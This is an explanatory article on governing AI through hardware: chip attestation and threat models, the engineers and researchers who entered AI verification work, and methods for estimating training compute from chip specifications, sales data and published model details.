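# Hardware and systems engineers in AI safety, and the research questions they opened

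## The problem engineers were asked to solve

AI governance is the work of making and enforcing rules for how companies and states build and use artificial intelligence. AI safety is a related technical field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. People who used to design chips, secure embedded devices or run datacenters now work in both fields, some as full-time researchers and others as advisers. They work on measuring how much computation it took to build an AI system, stopping thieves from copying finished systems, securing datacenters, and finding ways for parties to an agreement on AI to check each other's compliance.

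Most of this work follows from a choice that policy researchers made before many engineers arrived, which was to govern AI through its hardware.

### Why governance turned to chips

Building a capable AI system takes data, algorithms and computing power ("compute"). *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the case for regulating compute rather than the other two. Data and algorithms have a "copy problem": once someone has downloaded a paper or a dataset, they can easily pass it on, even if the original is deleted. The US government faced this problem in the 1970s, when it tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Some of the know-how behind AI systems can also leak without a download, through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a report from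 the American research organisation RAND.

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known kind, and Google's TPUs are another. An accelerator can do only a limited amount of work per second, so while one company is using it, another cannot. Whoever holds it can cut everyone else off by unplugging it. Inspectors can count accelerators and look up their specifications. Training a leading model takes thousands of them, usually in one place, and they draw a lot of power.

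Also, few firms can make these chips. According to Sastry and colleagues, Nvidia held over 90 percent of the market for datacenter GPUs, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC did about 90 percent of the most advanced contract chipmaking in 2020. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only ASML makes.

Rules for such chips would not affect most computing. High-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced as of 2023, according to earlier work cited in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). There were also few large buyers. In an interview from around 2023, *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, Heim, who co-led the 2024 paper, guessed that fewer than 100 actors in the world, and probably fewer than 30, were ordering more than a thousand chips for a couple of months. That number has probably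 grown.

The case for regulating AI through hardware has weaknesses, which its advocates acknowledge. Training methods keep getting more efficient, so a given capability needs fewer and fewer chips. Some narrow models could be dangerous even though training them takes few chips. And a training run produces a file, which can be copied. Hardware therefore gives a regulator some control over the making of the largest models, but much less over what people do with them afterwards. Heim had a more basic worry, which was that the policymakers he briefed "just always love hardware". He found himself telling them that it is not secure by default.

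### One training run through a datacenter

To see where an engineer might attach a meter or a lock, it helps to follow one training run through the building.

Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. An Nvidia H100, an accelerator from 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at a precision common in training, or 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, converts that to about 3,640 days of work for one H100, or a year's work for ten, on the generous assumption that every chip always runs at full speed. On the same assumption, a model needing 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy about 4,000 H100s for a year. Legal thresholds for large models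 use total FLOP, not FLOP/s.

Accelerators sit in servers, alongside an ordinary processor that manages them, and the servers are stacked in racks. In the training clusters that Meta (2024) described, every rack connects to two separate networks. The frontend network links the rack to storage and the rest of the datacenter. It brings in training data and sends out logs and saved copies of the model. Once a model is in service, it also carries users' requests and the model's answers. The backend network connects the accelerators to one another. It is much more demanding, because any two accelerators in the cluster must be able to exchange data quickly and without loss. Meta used copper cable within a rack and 400-gigabit optical fibre links between racks.

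A training run begins with random weights, the numbers that make up a model. A large model has too many weights to fit in one accelerator's memory, so software splits them into shards and places one on each chip. A batch of data arrives over the frontend. The accelerators calculate how each weight should change to improve the model's predictions a little, exchange partial results over the backend, and update their shards. This cycle repeats thousands or millions of times over weeks or months, which makes the backend traffic regular. Meta's engineers saw a small number of repetitive, predictable flows that switched on and off within milliseconds and could fill a link completely while they lasted. Every so often the system saves a checkpoint, a copy of all the current weights, to storage so that the run can resume from there after a failure.

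The last checkpoint saved during training is the finished model. In a study of weight theft that grades defences on a five-level scale, RAND (2024) cited a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and estimated that its weights fill terabytes of storage. Running the model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. A thief who copies the weights avoids the cost of training, and needs only some chips to run the model on and its architecture, which the thief might be able to infer from the weights.

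The picture of a single, regular training run is already somewhat out of date. Meta (2025) reported that its clusters had grown from 4,000 to 24,000 to 129,000 GPUs in less than two years. In the last months of that period, its workloads also expanded to include reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), synthetic data generation, and inference (running a finished model) across many machines. Each makes different demands on the network, so a monitoring method tuned to the old pattern may not identify the new ones.

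### Attestation and threat models

A regulator who wants to know what software a chip in that building is running could ask the operator and hope for an honest answer. The technical alternative is attestation, a signed statement by a device about what it is and what software it runs.

*ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, by the cryptocurrency research group Flashbots, describes how to check a chip without visiting the building. The manufacturer embeds a secret signing key in the chip. When the chip powers on, a small protected circuit called the root of trust inspects the firmware, the low-level software that starts before anything else. The circuit then produces a report on the firmware and signs it with the key. The report goes to a checking service, which can confirm from the signature that a genuine chip produced it and can compare the firmware with an approved version.

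Many processors also contain a secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, which is a protected area whose contents the machine's operator should not be able to read. These are ordinary commercial features. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, points out that Google uses on-chip mechanisms to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its datacenters, and that multiplayer games use similar hardware to combat cheating.

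Anyone who extracts the key can sign a false report that looks exactly like a true one. Whether that matters depends on who might try, so engineers write a threat model, which states which attackers a defence must withstand and what access and resources they have. In 1991 IBM sorted attackers into clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organisations. Ross Anderson, in the textbook chapter *Tamper Resistance* (2020), calls that ranking a bit dated, because clever outsiders now rent equipment that only funded organisations used to own. Engineers still use threat models, and a device that passes under one can be worthless under another.

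### The owner as adversary

Ordinary security protects an owner from outsiders. In the RAND study of weight theft, the owner is an AI company trying to protect its weights from criminals, foreign intelligence services or a bribed employee. The company chooses the security measures and wants them to work.

A rule about how AI chips are used may have to hold even when the chips' owner tries to break it. The party that declares how its chips are used is usually called the prover, and the party that checks the declaration is called the verifier. The verifier may be a domestic regulator and the prover a company, or both may be states. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the verifier's job into showing that the declared uses comply with the rules and showing that there are no large undeclared uses. By "large" they mean thousands of AI chips running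 for several months. They want methods that work even against a state determined to hide a violation.

Such a state has the chip in its own laboratory and can work on it unsupervised for as long as it likes. Shavit assumes that the prover has unlimited physical access, and reports that hardware-security specialists generally agree such access can undermine attestation. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) explains that the designs of commercial enclaves assume an honest manufacturer and a holder who will not physically attack them. A verifier facing a rival state may not be able to rely on either assumption.

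The problem of protecting hardware from people who have physical access to it is older than AI. A pay-TV company puts a smartcard in the home of a customer who might want to clone it, and a printer maker ships cartridges to people who would rather buy cheaper ink. Banks keep the keys that protect customers' PINs in sealed modules, partly because they distrust their own staff. In Anderson's account, the hard opponent to stop is the maintenance engineer, who can disable the sensors on one visit and extract the keys on the next. In *Building a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor*, Smith and Weingart (1998) stated the goal at IBM as a processor that runs programs safe from "an adversary with direct physical access" and can prove to others that it is genuine and untampered. Anderson and his students spent about five years attacking the IBM 4758, a leading product of this kind. They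 never defeated its hardware, though they did find ways to make its banking software leak keys. This is encouraging, but the 4758 guarded only a few keys for a bank, while an AI accelerator has to exchange data with thousands of others at full speed, and an attacker could gain far more by breaking it.

How strong a chip's defences must be depends on whether its owner minds being caught. Shavit assumes the prover is a "covert adversary", who will break a rule only if it can still appear to comply. Against such an owner, it may be enough to make the chip tamper-evident, so that any attempt to open it leaves a mark an inspector will find. CNAS considers this sufficient where occasional physical inspections are possible. Tamper evidence will not deter a state that no longer cares whether it appears to comply, so in that case the chip would have to be tamper-proof, meaning that it resists the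 attack or destroys its secrets before the attacker can reach them.

The prover, for its part, does not want to hand its weights and training data to a rival, and it may fear that a device for checking rules is really meant for spying. To address these concerns, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes fully open-source designs that every party can audit. Engineers therefore have to build a single device that keeps the verifier's keys from the prover and the prover's data from the verifier.

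### Four assumptions in the early proposals

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) complains that policy researchers, lawyers and political scientists wrote almost all of the governance literature on these mechanisms without working out whether anyone could build them, at what cost or against which threat model. This overstates the problem in recent work. O'Gara and colleagues' report, for instance, came out of a 2024 workshop that included hardware-security researchers. The complaint fits the laws better. Export controls on chips assume that someone can check who uses a chip after its sale, but they provide no way to do so. Ansari also finds that the European Union, the United States and Britain all rely on companies' own figures for training computation and have no independent technical way to check them.

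Four assumptions recur in the early proposals, and later sections test them.

1. A chip can keep a secret from its owner. CNAS wrote that a verifier can trust information from a secure enclave not to be forged, because of the enclave's security properties.
2. Computation can be counted. Sastry and colleagues wrote that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified".
3. A datacenter can be sealed without stopping its work. RAND's highest security level keeps stored weights on a completely isolated network, and Shavit's monitoring scheme relies on a cluster with no outside connection that still runs small amounts of training and inference.
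4. A workload run twice gives the same result. Shavit called a model's weights the "nearly-deterministic result" of a run's settings and data, so that a verifier could repeat a segment of the run and compare.

All four came with conditions. CNAS warned that commercial enclaves are not typically designed to stop a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. Sastry and colleagues were thinking mainly of chip capacity, and acknowledged that methods for measuring the computation behind a particular model were not yet fully standardised. RAND made an exception for weights in production use, and called for more research on how to serve a model at its highest security level. Because hardware noise makes two runs of the same training diverge, Shavit asked only that the results agree within a small margin.

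## Who moved into the field, and what the record shows

Those four assumptions came mostly from policy researchers and computer scientists. Testing them takes people who have built hardware or broken into it, and AI safety organisations have been trying to recruit such people since at least 2020. The evidence about who joined the field consists of staff biographies, career guides, job advertisements and workshop accounts. Organisations that want more engineers wrote most of it, so it shows whom they were looking for more reliably than how many they found.

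### The calls for engineers

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, interviewed Danny Hernandez on its podcast in May 2020 (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020, *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*). Hernandez, who measured AI progress at OpenAI, wanted people who had built chips for a living to forecast hardware trends. He guessed that they could be useful in policy too, but called this idea "pretty speculative" and said, "I haven't seen somebody from that background that is working in policy yet".

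Hernandez also suggested secure hardware as a speciality. His example was Spectre, a flaw that left a wide range of processors insecure whatever software they ran. He expected some of this work to be neglected, because only people who cared about AI going well would have a reason to do it. His interviewer, Arden Koehler, replied that there were probably large economic incentives to make hardware secure anyway, and he agreed. Both were partly right, because companies will pay for hardware that protects its owner, but few customers would choose to pay for a chip that reports on them.

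By mid-2023 the request had become much more specific. 80,000 Hours' career guide *AI hardware* urged people with hardware expertise to move into AI governance in the short term, to design ways of monitoring large training runs, assess whether on-chip mechanisms were feasible, and prototype new security features. Such expertise takes years of studying or working with hardware, and nobody working to reduce existential risk was an expert in some aspects of the subject. Engineers who wanted to keep their jobs could still offer to answer governance researchers' questions.

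The guide was also more discouraging than most recruitment texts. It warned that the career would not suit most people, that nobody was sure what needed doing, and that the work might do harm. Restricting access to chips could raise international tensions or concentrate power, and a system for monitoring computation could end up controlled by people who would misuse it. Someone who joined a chip company to gain experience might help make AI chips cheaper and so speed up AI, or might find the salary too hard to give up. Koehler had raised a version of this worry in 2020, when she pointed out that anyone influential enough to change a chip company's behaviour would probably have gained that influence by making better chips. Hernandez replied, correctly, that the same argument would count against most AI research, but this did not address her concern.

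The same guide has the closest thing to a census of the field. As of mid-2023, 80,000 Hours estimated that the equivalent of 3 to 12 full-time people were forecasting AI progress with a focus on hardware, and 10 to 20 were doing other work on compute governance. The guide's author got these figures by asking around, counting acquaintances and raising the upper bound to allow for people missed. They cover only people focused on existential risk, and they don't separate engineers from economists or lawyers. Nobody seems to have published a survey of how many engineers have joined since then, or what they did before, so the remaining evidence is individual cases.

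### Engineers who took up the work

Vincent Immler is the clearest case of a hardware-security specialist moving into AI safety. According to Oregon State University's *Vincent Immler*, he worked at IBM, at the security firm ESCRYPT and at Fraunhofer AISEC, a German institute for applied security research. He later worked as a cryptanalysis expert at a German government agency that serves the police and intelligence services. His paper on an anti-tamper envelope, a protective cover for electronics, won a best-paper award at a hardware-security conference in 2018.

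Governance researchers cited Immler's work before he published with them. In July 2024, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* drew on several of his papers and described obstacles to using enclosures to protect AI hardware from attackers. Cooling and the fast links between accelerators must pass through the casing without giving an attacker a way in. Less than a year later, Immler co-authored the report on hardware-enabled mechanisms by O'Gara and colleagues. He is still a professor of electrical and computer engineering, and he moved into the field by turning part of an existing line of research towards AI.

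Amodo Design is an engineering consultancy that now has a team for AI verification. It dates from 2013, according to the job site Escape the City's *Amodo Design*, and employs mechanical, electronic, firmware and software engineers for startups, universities and governments. In its job advertisement *AI Verification*, the firm says it builds proofs of concept and prototypes of complete verification systems, and talks to governments and AI companies that might use them. It wants to make it "inevitable that verification mechanisms are built", whether or not Amodo builds the final versions.

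Amodo Design's job advertisement is weak evidence of what the firm has done, but the firm has also published results, including *Memory Wipes*, which describes experiments on erasing an AI server's memory. The advertisement seeks governance researchers and technical writers as well as firmware and electrical engineers, so in this case an engineering firm is recruiting from the policy side.

Aytunç Ilhan still works in industry. He helps chipmakers control their manufacturing processes at ASML, which makes lithography machines. His Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative profile lists him as a research affiliate and mentions a fellowship at ERA, a research programme where he developed a threat model for advanced AI chips. He has degrees in electrical engineering and strategy, and he worked at NATO headquarters before joining ASML, so he had some exposure to policy before he took up AI governance.

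His case shows an engineer's finding changing someone else's design. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) reviewed the ways an attacker could sabotage a chip between design and the end of manufacture, and concluded that no single countermeasure gives enough protection. For example, an attacker might hide a malicious circuit in a component that the designer bought from another firm, or swap the piece of silicon inside the package, and no software update can repair such a chip once it is in use.

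In the same month, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cited this result as a reason to design a datacenter monitor that contains no processor both sides have to trust. Each side relies only on its own chips and uses passive optical splitters to watch what the other side's chips send. A citation like this one is evidence that the person's work made a difference, which most biographies lack because they record only a change of job.

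### People who trained inside the field

Naci Cankaya, the first author of that paper, came from physics rather than the hardware industry. According to *Naci Cankaya*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya took a master's degree in physics at RWTH Aachen University, then studied AI hardware and its supply chains in SPAR and MATS, two mentoring programmes for new safety researchers. Cankaya now works on technical governance at MIRI, one of the oldest AI safety organisations. By June 2026, Cankaya's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), about reproducing a GPU's rounding in software, had been accepted at an ICML workshop, where it won a Best Paper award. ICML is a leading machine-learning conference.

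In 2020 Hernandez advised engineers to start at organisations informal enough to take them on without a vacancy, and perhaps to get a quick credential such as a master's in public policy. He thought that someone with that degree and a hardware background would soon be among the best-credentialed people in the area. Fellowships have since partly replaced these routes. They are short, provide a mentor who already works on the subject, and suit people coming from a physics degree, as Cankaya did, or from years in industry, as Ilhan did.

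The mentors also pass on their own questions. Aaron Scher, who supervised Cankaya at SPAR, and Mauricio Baker, who supervised him at MATS, were each lead author of one of the reports that defined AI verification as a research area. When Cankaya's team set out to design a network monitor, it worked on two numbered subgoals from Baker's report.

Papers list their authors' employers but not their training, so it is often impossible to tell which route an author took into the field. That report lists both Lennart Heim and Gabriel Kulp under RAND. Kulp also went to a workshop in Berkeley in a personal capacity and led a discussion at another workshop in May 2026 under the name of MATS. A reader can't tell from these entries whether Heim or Kulp trained as an engineer. Anyone who counted engineers from author lists would get the wrong number, and probably would not know whether it was too high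 or too low.

### Advisers, and a gap in datacenter operations

Engineers who advise from their existing jobs are the least documented. The largest group appears to be around the SL5 Task Force, which is trying to make Security Level 5, the top level of RAND's scale, achievable for AI companies. More than 100 security engineering specialists from AI companies, the US intelligence community and elsewhere contributed to its work, according to MATS's *Guy*, a profile of a member of its technical staff. This is the organisation's own figure, and it could include both people who gave an afternoon and people who gave a year. Baker and colleagues also drew on interviews with 18 experts. These advisers may have had more effect on the designs than some of the people who changed careers, but this is very hard to check from the outside.

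Guy did change his line of work. He used to do low-level engineering for high-performance computing hardware and look for vulnerabilities in embedded devices, and he now leads the task force's datacenter project. He is the closest of these people to datacenter operations. None of their biographies mentions a career running datacenters, even though much of the research depends on what an operator would tolerate, such as how long a cluster can stand idle for an inspection or who may open a rack.

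### The Berkeley workshop

Around 40 people met for two days in downtown Berkeley to agree on how to verify a future international agreement on AI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, initiated the meeting. Cankaya published an account of it a week later, titled *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*. The meeting probably took place in early 2026, since Cankaya attended with a MATS affiliation but was publishing from MIRI by June 2026.

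The nine participants named in the account include Kulp, two people from the Future of Life Institute, and two from TamperSec, a startup that makes physical protection for AI servers. The group mostly agreed on the first version of a system to build. The prover would declare what its chips were doing. The verifier would check the declaration with devices that technicians could add to an existing datacenter, and would re-examine samples of the work on a separate cluster that let very little data out. The group intended the system to work between rival great powers without either having to trust the other's chips.

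The participants expected to build the device, so some of their discussion was about practical engineering. For a small demonstration, they compared two kinds of hardware for copying or fingerprinting network traffic. Programmable network cards are easier to experiment with, but FPGAs, chips whose circuits an engineer can rewire after manufacture, are more secure. They also found a possible conflict with Security Level 5, whose requirements for encrypting network traffic could interfere with a device meant to inspect it, and discussed workarounds. They made less progress on politics and did not agree on how much a working system would change national leaders' minds. They also found that China has essentially no community of researchers working on treaty verification.

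Cankaya described the field as "still tiny and bottlenecked by talent and funding", and wanted FPGA engineers, datacenter networking engineers, experts in optical chips and analogue circuits, cryptographers, and people who build hardware for high-frequency trading. Cankaya also wanted salespeople and veterans of arms control. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, also by Cankaya, calls for much the same mix of networking, hardware, security and entrepreneurial backgrounds. A list this specific shows which parts of the design the group did not feel able to build, though anyone recruiting has good reason to stress a shortage.

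A bigger meeting followed on 17 May 2026, when the research nonprofit FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety ran a workshop next to IEEE S&P, one of the main academic conferences on computer security. According to FAR.AI's report, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), more than 100 researchers and engineers came. The speakers included Adam Chlipala of MIT, on mathematical proofs that hardware and software are free of certain flaws, and Shahin Tajik of Worcester Polytechnic Institute, on detecting tampering. The two attendance figures, 40 and 100, are not evidence of growth, because the May workshop covered auditing and commercial uses as well as treaties, and it took place where security academics had already gathered. The workshop does show that established hardware-security researchers were willing to spend a day on the subject.

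### Who pays

Most of the visible funding is philanthropic. The Future of Life Institute initiated the Berkeley workshop and employs James Petrie, lead author of the 2024 proposal for flexHEGs, devices added to accelerators to check compliance with agreed rules. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, has issued a call for proposals on hardware-enabled mechanisms for AI verification. When a reader of Cankaya's account asked whether someone should found a startup to sell the technology, Cankaya liked the idea and suggested Longview as a possible funder if the startup were a nonprofit.

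Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has also put public money into the flexHEG work, but the work made little progress, at least at first. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* found no active flexHEG projects and concluded that progress had apparently stalled, because secure hardware costs a lot to develop and may not earn much.

By May 2026, more funding and jobs were available for verification in general. *AViD Workshop 2026* lists quick research grants from the organisers and an incubator for new organisations run by the funder Coefficient Giving. Amodo, RAND and the startup Lucid Computing were hiring researchers and engineers to build prototypes. The early stages need not be expensive. Cankaya and colleagues expected a demonstration of their network monitor to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with comparatively little spent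 on parts. But philanthropy could hardly pay to fit such devices to every large datacenter. One hope is that commercial demand will cover some of that cost, since customers and auditors may want proof of which model a company is really running.

### Who set the agenda

Engineers did not open most of these questions. Cankaya and colleagues name three major works that laid out the problems of AI verification. Scher and Thiergart wrote the first in 2024, and the other two came out in July 2025. One is a report by Baker and colleagues. The other is *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues), whose two lead authors work at Oxford's AI governance institute. The flexHEG proposal has a similar origin. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) credits four people, one of whom worked at a policy institute and two at ARIA.

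Interest in secure hardware goes back further. Hernandez recommended it in 2020, drawing on a new paper about how AI developers could make claims that others can check. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, was then a policy researcher at OpenAI and later co-wrote both of the July 2025 reports.

Policy researchers also recognized, without engineers' help, that chips might be untrustworthy. Baker and colleagues listed untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of on-chip mechanisms and proposed network taps and power sensors as alternatives that could work with insecure chips. Engineers and technically trained newcomers turned such warnings into design constraints. For example, Ilhan's threat model set constraints for the monitor that Cankaya's team specified.

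In June 2026, Cankaya published *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a draft design for a complete system, in the hope that engineers would point out its mistakes. Cankaya admitted that the threat model was underdeveloped and asked cybersecurity experts for help with it. Other open questions were more practical, such as how to supply electricity securely to the sealed environment where the checking takes place.

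## Counting computation from public records

Of those four assumptions, outsiders can test only the second, that computation can be counted, without anyone's permission. They use published papers, chip specifications, sales figures, building permits and satellite images to estimate how much computation went into a model, or how much a company or country could perform. They have no meter inside the chips, but a later section covers designs for one.

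### Two ways to estimate a training run

One method starts from the model. A language model reads its training text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction, which comes to 2 FLOP. Working out how to correct the weights takes about twice as much arithmetic, because the chip has to calculate how the error depends on each layer's inputs as well as on its weights. That adds 4 FLOP, so

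training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where the parameters are the weights. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, almost exactly the 3.14 × 10²³ that OpenAI published.

The calculation needs a correction for many recent models, which use a "mixture-of-experts" design. Each token passes through only some of the weights, and only those count. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that its model had 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion were active for any one token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Using the active parameters gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 671 billion would give 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 18 times too high.

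This method works only if the developer publishes the size of the model and of its training data, and several leading companies no longer do. The alternative is to start from the hardware:

training FLOP ≈ chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × seconds × utilisation

Utilisation here means the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve. Ten thousand chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, running for 90 days at 40 percent utilisation, do about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud provider already knows two of these four numbers, the chip count and the running time. In *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, Heim pointed out that providers must know both to bill each customer, though they have little insight into what customers run.

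### What the specification sheet leaves out

Hardware knowledge matters most for the other two numbers, peak speed and utilisation. An accelerator reaches its peak speed only if its arithmetic circuits never wait. In practice, they wait for weights from memory and partial results from other accelerators. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported utilisation of 38 to 43 percent on up to 16,000 H100s, with slightly lower utilisation on 16,000 chips than on 8,000.

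Engineers also use "utilisation" to mean the share of capacity that has a job to do. Heim used it this way in the same interview when he said that most datacenters probably run at 80 percent utilisation or more, because idle chips waste money. A chip can be busy all day and still do only 40 percent of the arithmetic it is rated for, so putting Heim's 80 percent into the formula would double the answer.

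A chip's peak speed depends on the number format. Chips can store each number in 16 bits or, less precisely, in 8. *AI Chip Sales*, by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, notes that halving the bits usually doubles the peak speed. The table shows how the example of 10,000 chips for 90 days changes with both numbers.

| Utilisation | 16-bit peak (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) | 8-bit peak (2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s) |
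|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 30% | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 4.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 40% | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 6.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 50% | 3.9 × 10²⁵ | 7.8 × 10²⁵ |

Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high again for calculations in which half the weights are zero and the chip skips them, but large training runs rarely work this way. A reader who used the highest 8-bit figure for the H100, about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, would estimate the same run at 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, assuming 40 percent utilization. That estimate would put the run over a legal threshold, even though the actual total may have been far below it.

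DeepSeek's run shows how the errors interact, because the company published the inputs for both methods. The main training took 2.66 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak speed but slower links between chips. The total of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP implies utilisation of about 34 percent of the 16-bit peak. But DeepSeek did most of the heavy arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, and utilisation was only 17 percent of the 8-bit peak, because using 8-bit numbers speeds up arithmetic more than it speeds up memory and networks. An analyst who knew only the chip-hours and the number format, and assumed the usual 40 percent, would have overestimated the run's computation by a factor of more than two.

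Some computation never contributes to the finished model. In one 54-day period, the Llama 3 run stopped 466 times. Of these stops, 419 were unplanned, and Meta attributed most of those to hardware faults. After each one, the cluster had to repeat whatever it had done since its last checkpoint. The hardware method counts this repeated work and the formula based on parameters does not, but the difference was small because Meta kept its effective training time above 90 percent. Abandoned runs and experiments can add more. DeepSeek's published cost, for example, leaves out its earlier research and trial runs. A treaty verifier who wants to account for every chip has to include this work, though a law about finished models may have good reason to ignore it.

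### From OpenAI's chart to Epoch's databases

The practice of estimating training runs in bulk goes back to *AI and Compute*, which Dario Amodei, Danny Hernandez and colleagues published at OpenAI in 2018. They used both methods, and when they knew only which chips were used and for how many days, they generally assumed that GPUs ran at a third of their peak speed. They counted every addition or multiplication equally, whatever its number format. They found that the computation used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. Girish Sastry, one of the colleagues, led the 2024 paper on governing AI through compute.

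Hernandez told Koehler and colleagues that AI progress was "one of the fuzzier things I've ever tried to measure". He contrasted it with a company's accounts, where revenue and costs relate directly to what the company cares about. He still thought that extending a trend line was one of the more reliable ways to forecast, as long as the forecaster had some idea of what would stop the trend.

The trend did change. For *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Heim, Jaime Sevilla and four colleagues assembled data on 123 systems and found that training computation had doubled about every six months since around 2010. Sevilla later co-founded Epoch AI, which has kept extending the data. Epoch AI estimates that training computation for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of four to six, which means it doubles every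 five months or so. It also estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest known run at the time.

### Estimating chip sales

As developers published less about their models, chip sales became more useful as evidence. Nvidia reports its revenue but does not consistently break it down by chip. Epoch AI takes Nvidia's revenue from computing products ($102.3 billion in the year to January 2025) and divides it among chip types using Nvidia's comments to investors. It then divides the revenue for each type by an estimated price to get the number of chips sold. For the last quarter of 2024, Epoch AI estimated sales of about 681,000 H100s and H200s at $25,000 each, with a 90 percent interval from 580,000 to 797,000.

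Epoch adds up different chips by converting them into "H100-equivalents" based on their peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic. For example, Nvidia sold roughly 139,000 H20s, which it had designed to stay within US export limits, in the first quarter of 2024. They count as only about 21,000 H100-equivalents.

In most of the intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound. Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia and least confident about Amazon's Trainium chips, for which it has to rely on indirect evidence. It also warns readers in the dataset not to take the Huawei intervals too literally. The figures cover five large chip designers. They include chips from the time of delivery, which may be well before anyone switches them on, and don't subtract chips that owners have retired.

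On this basis, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI found that the computing capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that result in *The Epoch Brief* and compare it with roughly sixfold growth in 2023. The growth rate is probably more reliable than the totals, because a constant error, such as a price that is always 20 percent too low, does not affect it, though an error that changes with each new generation of chips does. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant, and Epoch AI points out that Nvidia had not recorded sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026.

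*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an earlier paper that Heim co-wrote, found that the performance of the leading individual systems had doubled every nine months, because the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew by a factor of 1.6 a year. Its data on more than 500 systems covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity. The doubling time is the same as the one for worldwide sales, but neither result confirms the other, since sales could grow while the performance of the largest systems stayed the same.

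Customs records help show where computing capacity goes. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Smuggling complicates such figures, as a later section discusses.

The record on chip capacity largely supports Sastry and colleagues' claim that computing power is easy to measure. A small research group without access to any factory can estimate most of the world's supply to within a factor of about two.

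### Capacity for running models

Peak arithmetic is a poor guide to how well a chip serves users. To produce one token of an answer, a chip has to read every active weight from memory. An H100 can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, but with 16-bit weights a single user's request needs only about one operation per byte. The arithmetic circuits are therefore idle almost all the time unless the operator batches many users' requests so that they share each read of the weights. Batching is harder on long tasks, because the chip must also store and reread a separate record of each user's conversation. The H20 is more useful than its low rating in H100-equivalents suggests, because it has more memory than the H100 and reads from it faster.

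Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) introduced an index that compares chips on memory and on communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combined the index with the sales data to estimate the capacity available for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with many steps. That capacity grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6 times. The estimate for agents is less certain than the one for arithmetic, because it depends on which workload the index is meant to represent as well as on uncertain sales figures. It is easier to believe that capacity for agents grew faster than capacity for arithmetic, because newer chips have improved in memory and networking as well as in speed.

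### Estimating a datacenter from its power

Epoch uses permits, company statements and satellite images to work out where the chips went, which sales figures do not show. Large AI datacenters give off so much heat that their cooling equipment stands outdoors or on the roof. An analyst can count the cooling units and use the count to estimate how much power the building uses.

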